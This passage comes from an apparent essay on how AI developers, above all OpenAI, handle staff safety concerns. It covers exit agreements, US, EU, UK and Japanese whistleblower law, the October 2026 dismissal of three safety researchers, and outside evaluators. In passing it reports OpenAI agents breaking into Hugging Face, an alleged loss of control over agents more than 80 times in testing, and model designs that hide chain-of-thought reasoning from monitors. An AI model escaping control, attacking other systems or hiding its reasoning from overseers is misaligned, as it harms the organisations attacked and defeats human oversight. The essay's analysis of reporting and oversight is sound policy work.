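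If she leaves such details out, people may not take her seriously. When the Right to Warn signatories in 2024 blamed confidentiality agreements for their silence, Platformer complained in *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* that they "aren't offering many details".

### The 2024 exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company or reveal that they had made this promise. If they refused, its documents let it cancel their vested equity (shares they had already earned) or bar them from the sales where they could turn those shares into cash. Vox reported the terms on 17 May. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left in April, said he had given up his equity to stay free to criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

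Trade secrets can't justify a non-disparagement agreement, because it forbids even criticism based entirely on public facts. A confidentiality agreement is enough to protect the information itself. A former OpenAI employee who had signed a non-disparagement agreement would have broken it by calling the company's published safety tests too weak, even though she revealed nothing confidential.

Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents from 2023 that contained such provisions and bore his signature. Even if OpenAI never carried out the threat, few people with most of their savings in the company would have wanted to take the risk. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It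 also released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where the company had made the same promise to them.

In July, whistleblowers also complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements. They alleged that staff could face penalties for raising concerns with federal regulators and had to waive their right to whistleblower rewards, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan then asked Altman for details of the company's whistleblower protections so they could judge whether the federal government needed to intervene. The SEC does not appear to have announced any penalty.

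OpenAI published its *Raising Concerns Policy* that October, but it kept the ban on revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. Anthropic had a smaller version of the same problem. In July 2024 it acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses and said it would not enforce them. In its October 2024 framework, it promised not to use such clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns.

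### What American law lets a reporter disclose

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity from federal and state trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a lawyer or a federal, state or local official, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers secrets disclosed in court filings made under seal. Employers must mention this immunity in confidentiality agreements with employees and contractors. An employer that doesn't can still sue the worker, but it can't recover punitive damages or its lawyers' fees.

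The immunity doesn't excuse breaking into a system to get the evidence, and it may not end a lawsuit quickly. In 2016 the insurer Unum sued an employee, Timothy Loftus, who had taken company documents and given them to his lawyer. The judge refused to dismiss the case early because the court didn't yet know what the documents contained or whether Loftus had another use for them. An engineer who copies one test log is in a much better position than one who copies a whole folder.

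The main difficulty for AI safety concerns is that the federal immunity requires a suspected violation of law. SB 53 protects a covered employee who warns California's attorney general about a catastrophic danger even if no law has been broken, but the federal immunity may not apply to any trade secrets in such a report. A court would probably be reluctant to let the company sue her over a report that state law protects. Still, if she honestly suspects a violation, such as a misleading statement about the risk, she should say so in the report.

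The SEC's Rule 21F-17 instead restricts the employer. Nobody may impede a person from communicating with the SEC about a possible violation of securities law, and enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement counts as impeding. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over a confidentiality form, although it knew of no employee the form had silenced. The SEC has also applied the rule to a privately held company, Monolith Resources, which it fined $225,000 in 2023 for making departing staff waive their whistleblower rewards. The whistleblowers' allegations about OpenAI were similar.

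The rule helps an AI company's employee only if her concern involves securities. If the company had assured investors that it tests every model before release, the engineer's evidence might qualify.

### What the companies' policies add

In its 2026 policy, OpenAI lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" as misconduct. It also lists using communication channels the company hasn't approved, and taking documents outside its IT system unless the law protects doing so. Someone who sends a safety concern to an outside researcher from her own phone could therefore break a rule even if the message contains no secrets.

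OpenAI protects reports to outside authorities but doesn't explain how much confidential material those reports may contain. An employee has to work that out from the law, probably with a lawyer's help.

Anthropic asks people who report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy to leave out protected technical details. This makes sense for an anonymous form on an outside firm's servers. The engineer could write that the log for the March test names the wrong version and let the investigator check the log. Leaving out details would work less well if she were concerned that a new training method had made a test unreliable, because she might have to describe the method to explain the problem.

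### The dismissals of October 2026

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. Korbak and Balesni had led, and Wang had co-written, a 2025 paper arguing that developers should preserve the ability to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. In the summer of 2026, some people in the industry were discussing designs that would let models reason for longer while writing less down.

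Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with about two dozen members, including the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it.

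Korbak was meanwhile OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, which was investigating how the company's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Hindustan Times describes friction over this work between Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, who did not want METR to see the company's intellectual property, and Korbak, who thought METR would get too little access. METR hired Greenblatt to help analyse the logs, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

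On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Pachocki called the report "confused". OpenAI opened a leak investigation within weeks, and its security staff asked the three researchers, among others, to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. Some of those chats used disappearing messages. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous, separate meetings and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October, the day the Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals.

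The researchers described different explanations. Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted by The Indian Express (2026). Balesni said he was implicitly accused of leaking intellectual property to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

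Wang said OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for opening an executive's email. In her account, which Financial Express quotes, the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and hadn't removed it when she asked. She said her phone mixed the executive's messages with her own, and that she opened one by mistake and told the executive immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves it unclear what Wang did wrong.

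On 8 October the three published a letter to board members and OpenAI's safety bodies. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its researchers keep talking to outside experts. They also asked for clear rules on working with outside organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". The blogger Zvi quotes this passage in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. A research leader told staff that OpenAI strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

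OpenAI denied retaliation in a statement the next day. It said that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, that it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* adds that the company spoke of a "pattern of misconduct" without giving details.

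### What neither side has shown

OpenAI hasn't publicly identified any secret that the researchers disclosed or anyone who received one. It could probably describe the kind of information without revealing it, for example by saying whether it concerned a model's design or a personnel matter. It may have legal reasons for saying little about former employees, but Korbak says it gave him nothing in writing either. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information, and METR has since hired him.

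The researchers haven't shown that OpenAI dismissed them for their views on safety. Their main evidence is the timing of the dismissals and what they say managers told them. Advocacy alone doesn't convincingly explain the dismissals, because 1,385 other people signed the same petition for slower AI development as Wang, and OpenAI presumably still employs many of them. Her own rough guess is that the signatories made up 8–10% of all employees at frontier developers. Korbak and Balesni also had unusually close contact with outside evaluators, which could have made them obvious suspects in a leak investigation, or easy to blame if the investigation was dishonest.

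Both explanations could be partly true. Security staff might have found a real breach of the messaging rules, and managers might have treated it more harshly because they were tired of the researchers' complaints. An OpenAI spokeswoman confirmed that the company hadn't approved the use of Signal, but said this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak calls the disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, which is plausible, but they make the truth harder to establish and may have erased the evidence that would clear him.

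In a similar case earlier, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its safety team, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that he was really fired for raising a security concern with the board. The two disputes suggest that OpenAI's staff and managers disagree about what an employee may show to an outside researcher, but they don't prove a pattern of retaliation.

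If the three sue under SB 53, what they said inside OpenAI may matter more than what they told METR. Korbak says he spent months warning colleagues that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents. If he was a covered employee and had reasonable cause to believe this loss posed a catastrophic danger, the law may protect those warnings, and OpenAI would face the heavier burden of proof.

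### Developments to December 2026

Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted answers by 13 November, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any.

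The lawmakers, citing the New York Times, added that months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. OpenAI's August reply to an earlier letter from Casar didn't mention these warnings.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the former employees considered the agreements a retreat from Altman's September promise of employee-level access. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

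On the same day, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents. The state says that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public material and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

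Because of the lawsuit, an OpenAI employee who uses the attorney general's hotline may now be giving evidence to the state in a case against her employer. The hotline is the outside route that OpenAI's policy describes in most detail, and the policy still protects her if she uses it. If the state's allegation about redacted documents is true, her report would be more useful, because she may know what was redacted.

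### Whether a private evaluator is an outside authority

METR almost certainly isn't an outside authority under OpenAI's policy, because every example in the policy is a public body and METR is a private nonprofit. However, the definition begins with "include", which leaves room for other recipients.

| Who receives the secret | Federal trade-secret immunity | OpenAI's policy |
|---|---|---|
| A government official | Yes, if the disclosure is confidential and solely about a suspected violation of law | Protects reports made in good faith |
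| The employee's own lawyer | Yes, on the same conditions | Has no specific rule |
| An evaluator such as METR | Not expressly | Depends on what the company has authorised |
| A journalist | No | Treats unauthorised disclosure as misconduct, with a possible exception in the EU |

The immunity also applies to secrets that reach an official "indirectly", so an employee might argue that she gave METR a document to pass on to the government. Relying on that argument would be risky, especially if METR hadn't agreed to pass anything on.

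A better argument for Korbak is that if OpenAI assigned him to work with METR, discussing safety problems with METR was part of his job and he needed no whistleblower exception. The policy encourages staff to raise safety concerns in their normal work. But this argument covers only what OpenAI had authorised him to share, and neither side has published those terms. Even if he were right about the policy, he might not be able to enforce it, as AIWI warns.

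The November agreements make it clearer that assessors are not a confidential route for staff. OpenAI approves in advance which employees may talk to Apollo's six assessors, though the assessors can ask to speak to more people. If anyone else approaches them, the assessors must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a copy of an NPR story. An employee who wants to stay anonymous would therefore be unwise to approach them.

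Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and an essential part of the pilot. The public would learn that a gap exists, but not what an employee had tried to report.

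### How a few details identify a reporter

Secrecy also makes it harder to stay anonymous, because a secret is by definition something that few people know. Suppose the engineer works at a company with 5,000 staff and includes three details in her anonymous report. Sixty people know about the six-week gap, 25 attended the meeting she describes, and 30 have opened the test log. If these groups were random and unrelated, the number of people expected to belong to all three would be

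5,000 × (60 ÷ 5,000) × (25 ÷ 5,000) × (30 ÷ 5,000) ≈ 0.002

so anyone who fitted all three would almost certainly be the reporter. In practice, people who attend the same meetings tend to open the same logs, and perhaps six people would fit.

Being one of six suspects would give her some protection if the manager knew nothing else. But if the manager remembers her question in the team chat and so thinks her ten times as likely as each of the other five, the probability that she is the reporter becomes 10 ÷ (10 + 5), or 67%. If she leaves out the meeting and 20 people fit the remaining details, the probability falls to 10 ÷ (10 + 19), or 34%. Leaving out details also gives the investigator less to work with, so she should omit those that add least to the case.

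Access logs can identify her even if she writes carefully. If she opens the test log on Monday and the report arrives on Wednesday, an investigator can look up who read the test log that week. Waiting to report helps only if other people keep opening the test log, and the model may already be in use. Copying the test log to a personal device leaves another record and may break the company's rules.

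Quoting a document can also identify the person who leaked it, because a company can make small changes to the wording of each copy. With two possible wordings in each of eight places, it can make 2⁸ = 256 different copies. Anthropic guarantees 200 employees access to its unredacted Risk Reports, so this would be enough to give each of them a unique version, though nothing suggests that Anthropic does this. Paraphrasing prevents this kind of tracing unless the company has also varied the facts.

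Letting fewer people read a secret reduces the risk of a leak but also makes it easier to identify anyone who reports a concern about it. Korbak was an extreme case because, as METR's main technical contact, he would have been an obvious suspect whenever METR learned something OpenAI hadn't meant to share, even if METR had learned it from someone else.

### Ways to handle secret evidence

Cleared recipients are people a company or government has approved in advance to see secret material. American intelligence agencies have long relied on them. Under a 1998 law, an intelligence employee can take an urgent concern to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether the concern seems credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to Congress's intelligence committees. An AI developer could similarly clear a few experts in the attorney general's office to read about its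 model designs.

The intelligence system also shows how such a route can fail. In 2019 an inspector general judged a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence didn't forward it to Congress by the seven-day deadline, because the Justice Department advised him that it didn't meet the legal definition of an urgent concern. Congress received it only after a public dispute. A cleared recipient at an AI developer should therefore be able to contact an outside authority without the company's permission. More people would then know the company's secrets, and clearing experts who may later want jobs at a competitor would be contentious.

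Secure evidence storage would spare the engineer from copying anything. The company could automatically compute a cryptographic hash of every safety test log on the day of the test and send it to an outside custodian. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. Changing a single character of the file produces a different string, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct a detailed log from its hash. If the engineer later reports the test, an official can demand the log, compute its hash again and check whether it matches the custodian's copy. Because the company would hash every log, nobody would stand out by asking for it.

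A hash is easy to make and reveals almost nothing about a log, but it can't restore the log if the company deletes it. Storing full copies outside the company would solve that problem but create a very attractive target for spies. A sensible compromise would be to keep encrypted copies inside the company and divide the key between the board and an outside custodian, so that neither could open them alone. This would slow urgent access, and the board and the custodian might disagree about when to open a file.

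Companies could also name outside recipients in their policies and specify what staff may tell them, on which apps, and whether messages may disappear. OpenAI's three former researchers might still have disagreed with such rules, but they would have known what the rules were. The obvious drawback is that the company chooses the recipients. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes this criticism of OpenAI's assessors and notes that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect its intellectual property. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

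Any list of exceptions can also exclude the information that matters most. Anthropic's rules for METR are clearer than anything OpenAI has published, but an Anthropic employee worried about a design that hides a model's reasoning couldn't describe that design to METR. The policy should name a government recipient with the expertise to understand information in the excluded categories.

The easiest reform would be to separate leak investigators from the people who handle reports. OpenAI's policy lists Global Security Investigations as one place to report misconduct, and the same team questioned the three researchers about leaks. An employee who has read about the phone searches is unlikely to report a concern to that team. OpenAI could remove the team from the list and bar it from seeing reports sent to the Integrity Line.

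OpenAI could also require an independent review before it disciplines anyone who has recently raised a safety concern. The reviewer, perhaps a lawyer chosen by the board's independent members, would check whether the leak investigators had real evidence and whether the company would punish other employees for the same conduct. This would delay some justified dismissals, and employees who expected to be disciplined might file a report to get the protection. The company could limit the harm from delay by suspending a suspect's access to its systems during the review while continuing to pay her.

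A reviewer could still examine the October dismissals. OpenAI would have to hand over its evidence, and the researchers could provide any surviving messages. The reviewer could then publish, without revealing the secret, a short finding on whether any of the three had disclosed one and whether OpenAI had treated other staff the same way.

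## Staff employed in different countries

The federal immunity for trade secrets is American law, so a colleague in Dublin who sent the same test log to an Irish regulator would have to rely on Irish law. A developer can give all its staff the same web form, but their legal rights usually depend on where they work and which subsidiary employs them, even if the company trained the model in California and the executives who approved its release work there.

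Rights also differ within the United States. AIWI warns insiders that some safety concerns may fall outside existing whistleblower laws, especially outside California.

Anthropic's December 2025 policy listed hotline numbers for ten countries. A local number helps someone who prefers to report by phone, but it doesn't mean the law in that country protects the caller.

### The EU's Whistleblowing Directive

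The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), the Whistleblowing Directive, sets minimum standards that member states must write into their own laws. An employer with 50 or more workers must set up an internal channel, acknowledge each report within seven days and give feedback within three months of acknowledging it. The feedback must tell the reporter what the employer has done or plans to do, and why, but the investigation need not be finished by then. If the colleague in Dublin reports the outdated test on 1 March, she should get an acknowledgement by 8 March and feedback by 8 June at the latest.

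OpenAI sets no such deadlines for safety concerns, even in the EU section of its policy. But if the concern is also about a possible breach of EU law, national law entitles the employee to those deadlines.

The 50-worker threshold applies only to the duty to have a channel, while the ban on retaliation applies to employers of any size. OpenAI says its EU terms apply in "EU Member States with 50 or more employees", so someone in a country where it employs 30 people could wrongly conclude that she has no protection.

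The Directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including employees, the self-employed, shareholders, directors, trainees and people working for suppliers. It also protects former staff, job applicants, and colleagues or relatives who might suffer because of the report. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, OpenAI listed only current employees and contractors as protected. OpenAI's 2026 policy adds the other groups where EU law requires it. OpenAI therefore promises to protect an applicant who hears about a skipped test during a job interview in Dublin, but not one who hears about it in San Francisco.

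If the Dublin colleague loses her job after reporting, she only has to show that she made a report and suffered harm. The court then presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had justified grounds. In California she would first have to show that her report contributed to the dismissal. The Directive also prevents employers from using arbitration agreements to take these rights away, but SB 53 permits such agreements.

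She can go straight to a public authority, without reporting internally first, and keep her protection. Member states must still encourage people to report internally first when the company can deal with the breach effectively and the person reporting sees no risk of retaliation. The Council of the European Union (2019) argued that internal reporting helps to resolve risks early, and AI companies make the same argument.

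The rules on going public are stricter. The Directive protects someone who has already reported to an authority, with or without telling the company first, if nobody took appropriate action in time. It also protects someone who reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, such as a risk of irreversible damage. A developer's plan to publish the weights of an untested model might qualify, because nobody can recall weights once other people have copied them. The Directive can also protect someone who goes public because they fear that reporting to an authority would expose them to retaliation or would be unlikely to get the breach dealt with.

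OpenAI makes the first of these conditions sound easier to meet than it is. Its appendix suggests that the law may protect a public disclosure after a report made "internally and/or to a competent authority", but under the Directive an unanswered internal report is not enough by itself. An employee who relied on OpenAI's wording and went to a newspaper could lose her legal protection, unless another condition applied or her country's law was more protective.

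### Article 87 of the AI Act

The Directive covers breaches of EU law in listed areas, such as product safety and data protection. Someone worried about an AI model previously had to fit the concern into one of those areas. Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act.

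That protection began on 2 August 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. The EU's AI Office had opened its whistleblowing channel the previous November, so for more than eight months insiders who reported breaches of the Act had no automatic protection from retaliation. Eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* reports that the Commission acknowledged this. Until August, insiders' main protection was the AI Office keeping their identities secret.

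The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it trained the model. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks, so an employee in Dublin could argue that testing the wrong version broke the Act. Her argument would be weaker if the company had so far used the model only internally. In a guide for AI insiders, Koivula and Koch write that it is unclear whether the Directive covers risks that arise only from internal use.

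They also warn that some member states may be slow to add the AI Act to their whistleblowing laws. This is a smaller problem in Ireland, whose law already protects reports that someone has broken almost any legal obligation.

Koivula and Koch explain that EU protection depends on whether EU law governs the working relationship, not on citizenship. On their reading, it covers someone who works in the EU under a foreign contract and someone who works elsewhere under an EU employment contract. The Directive doesn't state this rule explicitly, so an engineer sent from the Dublin office to San Francisco for a year should ask a lawyer before relying on that protection.

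### Whether a group may run one central channel

OpenAI's Compliance team manages the Integrity Line for the whole company. Lawyers disagree about whether a centrally managed channel like this satisfies the Directive, because the Directive requires each "legal entity" to have a channel and every subsidiary is a separate legal entity.

The Directive lets entities with 50 to 249 workers share resources for receiving and investigating reports. The Council said this would ease the burden on small and medium-sized companies, which suggests that larger subsidiaries can't share them. The European Commission took that view in replies to companies in 2021. It said a group could keep its central channel, but each subsidiary with 50 or more workers also needed its own. A subsidiary with fewer than 250 could use the parent company's investigators, as long as it told the reporter and let her insist on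 a local investigation.

Companies answer that the Directive also allows a "third party" to run a channel, and that a parent company can be that third party. The Directive's preamble gives this reading some support, since it mentions companies receiving reports from workers at their subsidiaries. Germany accepted the companies' reading in its 2023 whistleblowing law, although the subsidiary remains responsible for stopping the breach. The EU's Court of Justice does not appear to have settled the question.

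The companies' practical argument is unusually strong for AI safety reports. The test logs, and the people who could rerun the test, are probably at the parent company, and an HR officer in Dublin may not have access to either. But the complaint is about the parent company, so the reporter may want someone outside head office to read it first. A local recipient could explain to her who would investigate in California and ask for her consent before forwarding anything. This would meet the Commission's main concerns and still get the report to people who understand it.

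Under the Commission's reading, whether a subsidiary can share resources with its parent depends on the subsidiary's size. If a Dublin office of 240 people hired ten more, it could no longer share its parent's resources, even though nothing had changed for the person making the report.

### OpenAI's country appendix

The appendix to OpenAI's policy has entries only for the EU, India, Ireland, Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Besides the terms already described, the EU entry lets people report by phone or ask for a meeting with Compliance.

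OpenAI's Irish entry lists outside recipients, including the Protected Disclosures Commissioner and the Data Protection Commission, and kinds of wrongdoing, such as criminal offences and dangers to health or safety. It leaves out breach of a legal obligation, the category that best fits a broken safety framework. It also includes gross mismanagement by any organisation, while Irish law covers gross mismanagement only by public bodies.

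The other three entries add little on AI safety. In India, staff can report sexual harassment to a special committee and ask for a temporary change of manager or workplace while it investigates. In Korea, OpenAI may need to confirm the identity of someone who reports harassment, so employees there can't count on staying anonymous. The UAE entry lists government bodies that can receive reports, but the company may have to reveal a reporter's identity to the authorities during an official investigation.

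OpenAI says that if a country where it operates isn't listed, either there is no additional law, the law doesn't apply to the company, or the law adds no terms. The UK and Japan aren't listed, although OpenAI has offices in London and Tokyo and both countries have whistleblowing laws.

### The UK and Japan

The UK left the EU before the deadline for adopting the Directive and has kept its own system, which dates from the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998. British law doesn't generally require companies to have a reporting channel, and it sets no deadlines for answering reports. It protects workers who reasonably believe that their report is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing, including a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to anyone's health or safety.

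British law protects staff who report wrongdoing in any country, including breaches of foreign law. A Londoner is therefore protected if she tells her employer that it breached California's SB 53 by releasing a model without a test its framework required. If no law required the test, she would have to argue that the release endangers someone's health or safety, or is "likely" to. British judges have read "likely" elsewhere in the law's list of wrongdoing as "more probable than not", which could exclude an improbable catastrophe. She could reply that people are in danger as soon as an untested model goes on sale, even if disaster is improbable.

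Workers can take concerns to the outside recipients on Parliament's list of "prescribed persons" under relatively easy conditions. The list includes the Health and Safety Executive, the Information Commissioner and members of the House of Commons. A worker must reasonably believe that her information is substantially true and falls within the recipient's area. The list has no general regulator for AI models. It also does not appear to include the government's AI Security Institute, which has the experts to judge a biological weapons test.

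California's attorney general isn't on it either. If the Londoner writes to that office, British law treats the disclosure much like one to a newspaper. She can still have protection, but generally only if doing so was reasonable and she had already told her employer or had good reason not to. OpenAI's own policy protects reports to any government body authorised to receive them, but she may not be able to enforce that promise.

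Japan's amended Whistleblower Protection Act took effect on 1 December 2026. If an employer dismisses or disciplines someone within a year of a report, the law presumes that the report was the reason. Managers who retaliate in this way can go to prison for up to six months, and the company can be fined up to ¥30 million. The amendments also protect freelancers and ban attempts to identify a reporter without good reason, which SB 53 doesn't explicitly do.

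Only employers with more than 300 workers must set up an internal system, though the ban on retaliation applies to smaller ones too. The Act's main limitation is that it covers only crimes and other violations that carry penalties under a long list of Japanese laws. Testing the wrong version of a model may not break any of them, so an engineer in Tokyo could have weaker protection for reporting it than one in London.

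### Chinese developers

Very little is public about how Chinese developers handle concerns from their staff. The zeros that DeepSeek and Z.ai got from the Future of Life Institute may reflect only a lack of information. Z.ai answered the institute's survey but declined the whistleblowing section. In the winter 2025 edition of the institute's assessment, Alibaba scored 7 out of 10 for describing clearly what people can report, but 0 for confidentiality and for anonymous two-way reporting.

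China has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to offer the public a way to complain and to publish how long they take to answer, so Chinese developers should have channels for users, but the rules don't require one for staff. Anyone can report threats to network security to the authorities, who must keep the person's identity confidential. An employee dismissed for such a report could claim unlawful dismissal under ordinary labour law, but would have no special presumption in her favour.

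A DeepSeek engineer in Hangzhou would take a serious risk by reporting a concern abroad. The EU's AI Office accepts anonymous reports from engineers and others with a professional connection to a model's provider, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). But China's Data Security Law forbids people in the country to give data stored there to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval, so the engineer might break the law by sending the office a test log.

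### The same worry in three cities

Suppose a large developer trains a model in California and sells it worldwide. In its published framework, the developer promised to test the final version for biological weapons risks, but engineers in San Francisco, London and Dublin all notice that the testing team used an older version. Each engineer works for the group's local company, and the Dublin company has 120 staff.

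| | San Francisco | London | Dublin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the law covers the report | The company broke its framework, and so SB 53 | The company broke a legal obligation, even though it is a Californian one | The same reason as in London, and possibly a breach of the AI Act |
| Internal rights | An anonymous process, if she is a covered employee | Protection if she tells her employer, but no general right to a channel | A channel, an impartial person to handle the report, and control over who learns her name |
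| Deadlines for the company | Monthly updates, if she uses that process | None | Acknowledgement in seven days and feedback within three months |
| Outside recipients | California's attorney general and other agencies | A prescribed person responsible for the subject | The Protected Disclosures Commissioner, a suitable regulator or the EU's AI Office |
| Remedies for retaliation | Probably damages, with lawyers' fees and a possible temporary court order | Compensation with no upper limit, and possible interim relief | Usually up to five years' pay, possible interim relief, and criminal penalties for the employer |

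The San Francisco engineer may have a legal right to report anonymously inside the company. The Dublin engineer doesn't, because the Directive lets each member state decide whether employers must accept anonymous reports, and Ireland doesn't require them to. If the company accepts her anonymous report anyway and her name later comes out, the law still protects her.

She has the clearest deadlines and the lightest burden of proof. But her compensation is limited to five years' pay, which on a salary of €150,000 is €750,000 and may be less than the value of the shares she would lose. In London there is no limit, and a tribunal could take lost shares into account, but a recent recruit there generally has to prove that her report was the main reason for her dismissal.

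It may also be hard to find an Irish recipient who understands the problem. Ireland hadn't yet designated a recipient for reports about AI when Koivula and Koch wrote their guide, which describes the law as of July 2025. They expected reports to national authorities to carry the strongest protection, but the Directive applies the same conditions for protection to people who report to EU bodies. The AI Office therefore looks like the better choice for a technical complaint. It aims to confirm receipt within seven working days and to say within 14 whether it can handle the case.

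If the three engineers trust each other and have the same evidence, the one in San Francisco should write to California's attorney general and the one in Dublin to the AI Office. Each would then be writing to a suitable authority and be protected by her local law. The engineer in London could safely raise the problem inside the company, but she has no equally suitable authority to write to.

### Sending a report abroad

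A report from Dublin contains personal data about the person who wrote it and the people it accuses. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the transfer of such data to the United States, so the company needs a legal basis, such as contract terms that the European Commission has approved or the American recipient's membership of the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. The company must also leave out personal details that are irrelevant to the case.

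Even when a transfer is lawful, the Directive generally requires the reporter's consent before her name goes beyond authorised staff. OpenAI promises in its EU appendix to obtain this consent. The same rule covers details that could identify her, such as being the only person in Dublin who works on biological evaluations.

The Dublin recipient could therefore send the investigator in California only the details needed to check the log, without saying which country the complaint came from. If those details would still identify the reporter, the recipient should ask whether she accepts the risk, because head office can't investigate without them.

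### One standard or local rules

A company could apply the strictest rules everywhere or follow the local law in each country. No country is strictest on everything, so a single standard would have to take rules from several laws. For example, it could combine California's anonymous reporting and monthly updates with the EU's seven-day acknowledgement and its requirement to get a reporter's consent before sharing their name.

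Most of this would take OpenAI little extra work, since it already makes similar promises to staff in Europe or for misconduct reports. Extending them to safety concerns and to staff in every country would mainly require sending more messages. Company lawyers may object that each promise gives a dismissed employee another ground for suing. That risk is real, but employees have little reason to trust a promise that the company is afraid to keep.

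Local law would still limit what a company could do. It can't promise full anonymity where the law may require it to identify the reporter, and it can't add itself or anyone else to Britain's list of prescribed persons. But it could promise in every employment contract to justify any dismissal that follows a report, which would give staff outside the EU something close to the EU's presumption of retaliation.

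It is probably best to have one procedure for everyone, with a page for each country on who outside the company can receive reports, what remedies are available and what time limits apply. In Ireland, someone dismissed for reporting a concern normally has 21 days to ask a court for interim relief, which can keep her salary coming until the full hearing. In London, she has seven days to ask a tribunal, and OpenAI's appendix has no page that gives this deadline.

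## Reports from contractors, evaluators and the public

Many people who notice something wrong with a model don't work for its developer, and the rules made for staff often leave them out. SB 53's protections against retaliation, for example, exclude contractors.

| External reporter | What they may see | What they risk |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor, such as someone who rates a model's answers for a data-labelling firm | Dangerous answers, careless instructions, poor security at the firm | Their job or their next assignment |
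| Outside evaluator or research partner | Test results, unreleased models, sometimes internal records | Access to the next model, and sometimes funding |
| Security researcher or user | Flaws in the product on sale | A suspended account or a lawsuit |
| Organisation that a model has harmed | Damage to its own systems, often without knowing whose model caused it | More damage while it looks for the source |

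### Contractors

OpenAI counts "anyone else providing services" to it as personnel, so a contractor can use the Integrity Line and is promised the same protection from retaliation as an employee. However, OpenAI tells members of the extended workforce in a footnote to report misconduct to their own employer first if it doesn't involve OpenAI employees and isn't an emergency. The employer then lets OpenAI know "as appropriate".

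That is sensible if one rater at a labelling firm bullies another, since OpenAI could do little about it. But suppose a supervisor at the firm, which earns money for each rating, tells the team to mark answers about dangerous pathogens as safe without reading them. No OpenAI employee is involved and nobody is in immediate danger. Under the footnote, a rater who objects should complain to the firm that gave the instruction, which would decide whether to tell OpenAI.

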